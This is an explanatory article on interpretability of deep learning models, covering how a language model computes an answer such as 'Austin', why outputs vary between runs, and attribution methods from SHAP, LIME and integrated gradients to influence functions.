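# Explaining why a deep learning system produces a particular output, and whether its failures can be predicted

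## What is to be explained when a model gives an answer

In deep learning, a neural network learns its behavior from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. The network is a very large calculation, and its adjustable numbers are called weights. Today's chatbots and AI agents run on language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text piece by piece. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every number in it and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but explaining why it gave a particular answer is much harder. The field that works on this is called interpretability. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), defines the term as the degree to which people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. The opposite is a "black box", a model whose decision process is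 opaque even to experts.

Much of the practical interest is in failures, meaning outputs that are wrong or unwanted by a standard set beforehand. A hospital that relies on a model wants to know why the model made past errors, and wants even more to know which patients the model will get wrong in the future.

### From the prompt to the word "Austin"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". In *MicroLens* (November 2026), Zahedi, Zhu and Wu gave the same sentence to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download. Gemma also gave "Austin", with a probability of 92%.

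The calculation of that word starts when a program called a tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The Dallas sentence has about ten tokens. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector, which in Gemma contains 2,560 numbers. These numbers and all the others the network computes on the way to its output are its activations.

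The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 34 in Gemma, and every layer adds something to each of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as a simple sum, leaving aside some rescaling:

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of attention + output of the neurons

Attention moves information between tokens. For each position, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and every earlier one. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the "values". *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy calculation for the three-token text "refund order please", in which the last position puts 44% of its weight on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on itself. Attention can carry information about "Dallas"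 to the last token of the Dallas sentence, "is", in the same way. The neurons work on one position at a time. They multiply that position's vector by a table of weights, apply a simple nonlinear function (one common choice turns negative numbers into zero) and multiply the result by a second table.

After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next token. The model compares it with a learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary, which gives each possible next token a score z. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

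p(token) = exp(z(token) / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over the whole vocabulary

T is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. Hydari and Iqbal show its effect with an imaginary customer-support agent that has only four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

At temperature 1, the token for looking up the customer's order gets about 64% of the probability, and the token for escalating the case gets 20%. Halving the temperature raises the lookup token's probability to 87%. Doubling it lowers that probability to 45% and raises the probability of the least likely token, the token for refusing the request, from 2% to 8%.

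Once the network has calculated a probability for each possible token, a separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one. It usually samples, which means dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, then generating a pseudo-random number and picking the token whose segment contains it. The decoder appends that token to the text, and the whole calculation runs again for the next one.

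An output therefore depends on both the probabilities the network computes and the random draw that turns them into a word. If Gemma's 92% holds at temperature 1, about eight runs in a hundred will begin with something other than "Austin". The network computes the same probabilities for that first word in every run, so nothing about it explains why one run gives the wrong answer and another the right one. Most attempts at explanation therefore address why "Austin" got 92%, not why a given run produced it. The draw deserves more attention in long texts and in agents that act on their outputs, because an unlikely early token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute everything after it. In the support example, such a token could send a customer to a human agent instead of to an order lookup.

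### Why the same prompt can still give different answers

Users who want repeatable answers set the temperature to zero. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be applied at zero, and the software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time rather than drawing one at random. Commercial services can still give different answers to the same prompt at this setting.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the same request can produce different results. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on its order. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of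 the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a user's scores. Horace He also pointed out that the same multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one chip, gives the same result every time, which counts against engineers' frequent explanation that the differences come from a race between the chip's parallel cores. The server would also give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set.

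Horace He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the summing routines were rewritten so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all thousand responses were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

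Later work found other causes of the same effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different texts from the same model, prompt and hardware by switching between two common 16-bit number formats. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports divergence even among requests that ran alone, because the server sometimes reused stored results from earlier text and sometimes recomputed them. The effect doesn't always appear. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output for one prompt diverged from its solo run at token 58 in a batch of 8, but matched it throughout in batches of 32 and 128.

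Rounding changes the chosen word only when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities across repeated runs of four models and found that they varied noticeably between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. If "Austin" has a probability of 92%, no other word is close, so server traffic is very unlikely to change the answer. But if a model gives one word 48% and another 47%, the explanation for its choice may lie partly outside the model, in what other customers were asking at that moment.

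### Why the weights do not give the rule

If variation from random sampling and rounding is removed, so that Gemma answers "Austin" every time, the calculation can be inspected in full. Using roughly four billion weights, Gemma produces about 87,000 numbers between its layers for each token of the Dallas sentence, or about 870,000 in all, but none of them is labeled with what it represents.

No engineer chose the weights either. Training starts with a network that can do nothing useful and adjusts its weights, over an enormous amount of text, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher scores. People designed this procedure, and its principle is simple, but as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Lindsey and colleagues compare this to biology, where the basic principles of evolution are straightforward but the organisms it has produced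 are extremely intricate. Gemma's weights contain whatever leads from "Dallas" to "Austin", but nobody wrote it as a procedure or documented it.

Someone who has the weights can predict the model's output on any prompt by running it, but this requires having the prompt already and covers only one prompt at a time. Nobody could run the model on every possible prompt. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of only twenty tokens. To predict outputs on inputs that nobody has tried, a user needs a rule, which is a general statement, shorter than the model itself, of how the model treats a class of inputs. One such rule would be that the model, when asked for the capital of the state containing a city, works out the state and then gives its capital.

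One correct answer is weak evidence that a model can answer other questions of the same kind. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might work out Texas and then its capital. It might also have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both procedures give "Austin", but only the first would help with a city that rarely appears in print. Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma on 46 prompts of this form, each about an American city, and it answered 25 correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa, or repeated the city.

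Explaining one output is different from finding a rule that predicts others. A completely accurate account of why Gemma produced "Austin" may be no help in predicting the model's output for a question about Tampa.

### Why Austin rather than what?

The question "Why did the model say Austin?" is also ambiguous, because the right answer depends on what Austin is being compared with. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton the idea that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Lipton called the event the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would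 also have been a reason to do that.

The Dallas prompt has several natural foils, and each one makes a different part of the prompt important. The model answers "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because the prompt mentions Dallas and not, say, Oakland, and it answers "Austin" rather than "Texas" because the prompt is about the state's capital and not the state itself. "Texas" and "Dallas" are the most useful foils for an engineer because Gemma would have given one of them if it had made the kind of mistake it usually makes on other cities.

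Choosing a foil simplifies the mathematics too. In the softmax formula the probability of "Austin" depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary. In the ratio of two probabilities the long sum cancels, which leaves

ln( p(Austin) / p(Dallas) ) = ( z(Austin) − z(Dallas) ) / T

To explain why a model chose one word rather than another, we can ignore whatever raised both words' scores by the same amount and explain only the difference between them. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to GPT-2, an early language model, which continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard method for scoring the influence of each input word usually gave the highest score to the last one, "from", which explains why a word ending in "-ing" had to follow but not why the model chose "barking" among such words. The influential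 word was "dog" when Yin and Neubig asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it chose "barking" rather than "walking".

The right foil, meaning the answer that the output is compared with, depends on who is asking. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), a listener may have a different foil in mind from the one an explanation addresses, so explanations should state their foil. A schoolchild who expected "Houston" needs a fact about Texas, not about the network. A user who got "Austin" today and "Dallas" yesterday wants to know why the answer changed. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a separate kind of question, because it compares two things that both happened, whereas "why Austin rather than Dallas?" compares an actual output with an imagined one. The explanation for this user may be random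 sampling or server load. A complete request for an explanation therefore specifies the output, the alternative and who is asking.

### Where to look, and what counts as a good answer

Researchers look for explanations in four places. The first is the input. They delete or change words and see how the output changes, or estimate the effect mathematically. For the Dallas prompt this would presumably single out "Dallas" and "capital", though Barez and colleagues caution that such methods identify which inputs matter and not how the model gets from them to its output. The second is the training data, where the explanation might be a set of pages about Texas that pushed the weights toward "Austin". This accounts for where the behavior came from but also leaves the computation unexplained. The third is what the model writes, either when asked to explain its answer or in the reasoning that many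 models produce before they answer. The fourth is the computation itself, where researchers read the activations and change them while the model runs. Both teams did this with the Dallas prompt when they swapped Texas for California inside the model and got "Sacramento".

The model's own account is the easiest of these to obtain and to follow. A typical reply would be "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." This is a good reason for the answer, but it would be just as good if the model had memorized a link between the two cities and never used Texas.

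Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction its usual form. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. It can be one without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, worse than one that nobody believes.

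Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. A reader who knew enough about the model to judge would not have needed the explanation. Showing that explanations help people in their work does not prove that they are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

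We probably can't expect complete faithfulness, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. This is sensible, but faithfulness is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes it as still an open problem, because researchers can assess it only through indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

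### Inputs unlike the ones already tried

Researchers call an input in-distribution if it resembles the inputs used to develop a model or method, and out-of-distribution if it differs from them systematically. Suppose a team develops an account of how Gemma answers questions about American cities. Another question about an American city is in-distribution for that account, but a question about the capital of the country containing Zurich is out-of-distribution, even though Gemma's training data must have included plenty of text about Switzerland.

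Zahedi and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Gemma got 30 of 51 questions about cities around the world right, slightly better than its 25 out of 46 on the American questions, and it made similar errors, such as "Switzerland" for Zurich. But the order of steps typical of the American questions mostly failed to appear inside the model. The numbers are small and come from one model, but they are enough to distinguish the failure of an explanation from the failure of the model. An explanation can stop applying while the model works about as well as before, and the model can fail on ordinary inputs, as it did with Tampa.

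A model's outputs alone give little warning of its failures. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them in very different ways, with one using a shortcut that fails as soon as the inputs change. This is the best reason to want to know how a model works before relying on it. Many researchers also assume that such knowledge will make AI systems safer, but the same survey calls this assumption "largely untested". Others argue that some failures will remain however much anyone learns about the model. Can users who understand a deep learning system predict when, where and why it will fail, or must they plan for failures they cannot foresee?

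## Finding which parts of the input mattered

The most direct way to find out whether a word in a prompt mattered is to change it, run the model again and compare the probability of the output. Researchers call this occlusion when the change masks or deletes part of the input. The result is an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. Occlusion works on any model because it needs only inputs and outputs. Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 92% on the Dallas prompt. If that fell to 4% without the word "Dallas", the attribution for "Dallas" would be 88 percentage points.

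The person running the test has to decide what, if anything, replaces the removed words. Deleting "Dallas" leaves "the capital of the state containing is", and some of the drop in score might come from the broken grammar. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that scores can drop because the network never saw anything like the altered input in training. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" keeps the sentence natural, but then the change in score measures the effect of naming Dallas rather than Oakland, not the effect of mentioning a city at all. The replacement is a second foil, on the input side, and the score means little unless the explanation states which replacement was used.

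### Words that work together

Changing one word at a time gives misleading results when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose "Austin" has a probability of 2% when the prompt contains neither "capital" nor "Dallas", 4% with only "capital", 10% with only "Dallas" and 92% with both. (All these numbers are invented except the 92%.) Removing only "Dallas" from the full prompt lowers the probability by 88 points, and removing only "capital" lowers it by 82. These drops add up to 170 points, although the two words together raise the probability by only 90.

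Deleting parts of the input one at a time can also make important parts look unimportant. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas, Texas, is", either place name might be enough. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 92% with both names, 90% with either one alone and 2% with neither. Deleting one name then lowers the probability by only two points, so a user who tested the names separately would conclude that neither matters.

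The Shapley value deals with both cases. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 to divide the gains of a joint project among its members. The members join one at a time, each gets credit for the increase at the moment of joining, and the credit is averaged over all possible orders. For words in a prompt the formula is

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

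Here n is the number of words, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the probability of the output when only the words in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With two words there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

φ(Dallas) = ½ × (10 − 2) + ½ × (92 − 4) = 4 + 44 = 48 points

φ(capital) = ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (92 − 10) = 1 + 41 = 42 points

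The scores now add up to the 90 points that the words contributed together. In the "Dallas, Texas" prompt, each place name gets ½ × (90 − 2) + ½ × (92 − 90) = 45 points, again totaling 90. But the scores for the two prompts are now almost the same (48 and 42 in the first, 45 and 45 in the second), although the model needs both words in the first prompt and only one of them in the second. A single score per word can't show that difference, and finding out what would happen without "Dallas" still requires running the model without it.

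Lundberg and Lee (2017) made Shapley values a standard tool, under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among all methods that give each part of the input one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values have three properties. First, the scores plus a fixed starting value sum exactly to the model's output. Second, absent parts get a score of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, that part's score does not fall.

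Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with each added token. Ten tokens give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion, so SHAP estimates the values from a sample. The computation needed for long texts still limits its use, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026). Most models also can't accept an input with missing parts. Lundberg and Lee replace the missing parts with values from other examples and average the results, usually assuming that the parts of an input are independent of each other. The parts of a text rarely are independent, so some of the combinations will be sentences nobody would write.

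### A simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach with LIME, which imitates the model in the neighborhood of one input. LIME treats the input as a list of pieces that are either present or absent, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a picture. It makes thousands of copies with random pieces missing and runs the model on each of them. It then fits a weighted sum g to the model's results f, choosing the weights that minimize

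sum over copies z of closeness(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

so that copies resembling the original count most. The user limits how many pieces may have a weight, for example to ten, and these weights are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME can fail. If a weighted sum approximates the model poorly even near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form, though the size of the fitting error gives some warning. The choice of pieces can also rule out an explanation. For example, no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as retro. The formula for closeness is also a choice, and Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular formula and no limit on the number of pieces, LIME returns Shapley values. That formula gives the most weight to copies that have nearly all the pieces or hardly any.

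LIME's best results came from explaining models that had learned the wrong thing. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity and got 94% of test posts right. LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new set of websites about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the newsgroup posts, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites. Someone choosing by test accuracy alone would have picked the worse classifier, but most people without machine learning training picked the better one after reading explanations for a few posts.

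In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The team then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students saw the photographs first without explanations and then with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow for the misclassified husky.

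| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The hospital in the earlier example would want this kind of explanation because it applies beyond the one photograph. "Snow means wolf" is a rule that people can use to predict which huskies the classifier will get wrong. But the experiment was an easy one. The team had built in the shortcut on purpose, people can see and name snow, and 12 students had suspected the shortcut without help.

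*LIMEtree* (2020) questions the picture itself. LIME "removes" a patch by painting it in its average color, but a patch of snow painted this way still looks like snow, so the model's output may barely change. Painting patches black gave different attributions, so the choice of color can change which parts of an image appear to matter. Those tests used a classifier with many more labels, including chihuahua and Eskimo dog, so they don't settle what happened in the original experiment. In any case, the 60 photographs had revealed the snow rule without LIME.

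### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Anyone who has the model's weights can use gradients instead of removing parts of the input. The gradient of an output score measures how fast the score would change if one number in the input changed very slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the input numbers, which in a language model are the numbers in the tokens' vectors. The method fails where the score has leveled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output.

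Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of [ ∂F/∂x(i) at the point b + α(x − b) ] dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, F is the output score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the path are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

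Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for pictures and vectors of zeros for text, although no word has a vector of zeros. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a reasonable way to represent the absence of input. A pixel that is black in the photograph equals the baseline, so the formula always gives it a score of zero, even if the model recognized an animal by its black ears.

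Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree when both use the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it stays the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because they add the inputs one at a time in each possible order, and the output rises only when the last one is added. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". They had hoped to settle the choice between methods by listing properties that only theirs has, but other researchers found counterexamples to their claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives corrected lists, which help a user who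 already knows which properties the task requires.

The method can still reveal surprises. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they call for, integrated gradients showed that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

For images, researchers usually display attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels stand out. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to name objects in photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until all the weights were random. They redrew the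 maps at each stage.

Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same outline of a bird for a trained network and for one that could not recognize anything. So did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which scores larger regions using one of the later layers, passed the test because their maps differed between the two networks.

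After the randomization, the signs of the integrated gradients scores were unrelated to the original ones, so the method was sensitive to the change. But a person looking at the map might well have missed it, because the bird was still visible. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline the photograph shows through.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training images and did no better than chance on new ones, yet some of their saliency maps still traced the shapes of the digits. The team also found that the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a model.

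*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes a sanity check depends on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its map differed visibly from that of a random network. In a photograph with one object in the middle, a map that explains the prediction can look the same as one that only outlines the object, so failing on such photographs doesn't prove a method useless everywhere. These failures do show that looking right isn't enough reason to accept a map. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that people can alter an image to change the map almost at will without changing the network's prediction.

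### What an attribution cannot tell its user

A method may respond to the weights as it should and still not answer the user's question. Suppose a bank's model has a single input, the credit score, and gives an applicant with a score of 700 a 60% chance of approval, compared with 20% at the baseline score of 500. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to be the whole difference, 40 percentage points. An applicant who takes this as advice to raise the score could be misled, because the attribution depends only on the model's outputs at 500 and 700. It would be the same whether the chance of approval rises or falls between 680 and 720.

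Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if a model merely adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. The user wants to know which of two behaviors the model shows when one input moves within a small range around its present value, for instance rising or falling, and has only the attribution to go by. The theorem then states

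specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of correctly recognizing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognizing the second, each for the model where that chance is lowest. A coin toss gives one half for both, which already reaches this limit. As in the bank example, the proof shows that for any behavior near the input and any attribution value, some network has both, because its output can vary as needed further from the input.

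The theorem assumes that the input can vary over a continuous range, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for inputs with more than a few separate values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the range in question, and the family of possible models must be flexible enough to vary freely there, as neural networks of moderate size are. The theorem also assumes that the user knows nothing else about how training or the data narrowed down the possible models.

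The last of these assumptions matters most, because trained networks might behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on the images. The networks were small by today's standards, and none was a language model.

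Some questions can still be answered. If the model is a weighted sum, all the usual methods recover its behavior. Gradients correctly measure the effect of very small changes. Integrated gradients still divide up the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees. A user can always answer a question about nearby inputs by running the model on them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an output, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of catching a real effect. That assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels checked.

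When inputs are correlated, equally good models can rank their importance differently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that experts verify a system's outputs instead of attaching explanations to them afterward. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, as the newsgroup classifier shows. Attributions are useful for forming suspicions about what a model relies on, which people can then test by changing the input.

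### Long prompts and current language models

Developers have adapted all these methods to language models, and most recent evaluations use some form of deletion test. The tester removes parts of the prompt in order of their scores and records how quickly the probability of the model's original answer drops. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) introduces a method and reports that it came first on all five measures. A sentence in the prompt often affects the final answer through text that the model writes in between, so *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through that text. This did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two models with eight billion weights, by 11% on average.

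These wins are hard to interpret because each method's inventors chose the tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also found a flaw in a common form of the test, which blurs each word by an amount that depends on its score. Methods with different spreads of scores blurred different amounts of text, so part of the measured advantage came from the amount of blurring. Some evaluations are also small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models but only seven prompts. All of these tests judge an attribution by what happens when someone deletes text, and a user who has a particular deletion in mind can test it directly without an attribution.

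This is harder than in the Dallas example because the output is often a long text that differs from run to run. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, point out that comparing one answer before an edit with one answer after it therefore can't show that the edit caused the difference. Their method replaces a token with a close neighbor in meaning, samples many answers to both prompts and converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" count as nearly the same. It then checks whether answers to the edited prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from each other. In one illustration, the answer to a request for legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.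 *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to any edit of a prompt, and reports both the size of the effect and how likely a difference of that size would be by chance.

If the user can say beforehand which outcome matters, it is enough to count how often it occurs with and without a given detail in the prompt. Suppose a customer-support agent escalates a case in 60 of 200 runs (30%) when the prompt mentions that the customer is a lawyer, and in 30 of 200 (15%) when it doesn't. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 23 percentage points. With the same rates but only 20 runs of each prompt, it would be about −10 to 40 points, so the mention might have no effect. It helps to include a control edit, such as replacing "lawyer" with "teacher", because almost any change to a prompt shifts the answers a little.

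Testing many words creates false alarms. Among a hundred words with no effect, about five will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scanning study that deliberately made this mistake and found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish. Deleting 200 sentences one at a time, with 50 samples for each, takes 10,000 runs. Deleting ten blocks of 20 sentences first, and then each sentence in the block that had an effect, takes about 1,500. Deleting blocks also reveals some effects that single deletions miss, but if a long prompt states the same fact on its first and last pages, the effect appears only when the user removes both.

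## Finding which training data shaped the output

Editing a prompt shows which words a model responds to, but not why it learned to respond to them. To find out why, researchers use training-data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to an output. For example, a web page's score estimates how the probability of "Austin" would have changed if that page had been missing from the training data.

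### Training again without one example

The most direct way to test whether a page of training data shaped an output is to remove the page, train the model again and compare the outputs. Each page tested requires at least one full training run, and one is rarely enough because random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, also change the model.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran this test on GPT2-small, a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million weights. To measure the effect of 50 texts, they trained the model on a set of 1,024 short texts, then trained it again without each of the 50 in turn, and repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

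A method that requires less computation is to train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples each model was trained on. An example's coefficient is its attribution. This still takes far too many training runs for a large language model.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of an example without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. Instead of removing an example z, the method asks what would happen if z counted slightly more in that average, by an amount ε. The lowest point would move slightly, and calculus gives the direction and speed of the movement. The effect on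 an output score f is

influence of z on f = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. Both gradients are taken with respect to the weights, whereas integrated gradients uses the gradient with respect to the input. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on z, and with the minus sign it gives the change in the weights that would fit z better. H is the curvature of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from its lowest point. In directions where the loss rises sharply, the rest of the training data keeps z from moving the weights far, and multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this. The first factor, the gradient of f, converts the change in the weights into a change in the output. To explain "Austin" rather than "Dallas", f can be the difference between the two words' scores.

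Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its output, and trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 5. The curvature is 1, the gradient of the output is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of the 9 is 4. Removing one of three examples means setting ε to −1/3, which predicts a change of −1.33. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, a change of −2. The estimate is a third too small because the formula is exact only for tiny changes, and removing one example in three is a large change. With a thousand examples, the error would be about 0.1%.

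The formula's assumptions don't hold for large networks. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss is flat in many directions, so H may have no inverse. Researchers therefore replace H with a simpler matrix that can't have negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. These changes slightly alter what the formula estimates, which is now how the model would change if someone pushed it toward z while keeping its weights and other predictions close to their current values. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, warn that this estimate would probably miss larger reorganizations of the network during training.

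The matrix is also enormous, with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 16 trillion entries to about 21 million. They applied EK-FAC only to the neuron layers and left out attention.

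### What influenced four Anthropic models

The method still needs a gradient for every training text it scores. Computing gradients for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model, which already cost millions of dollars in 2023. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only part of the data, at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, and reused each gradient for many outputs. They studied four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion weights.

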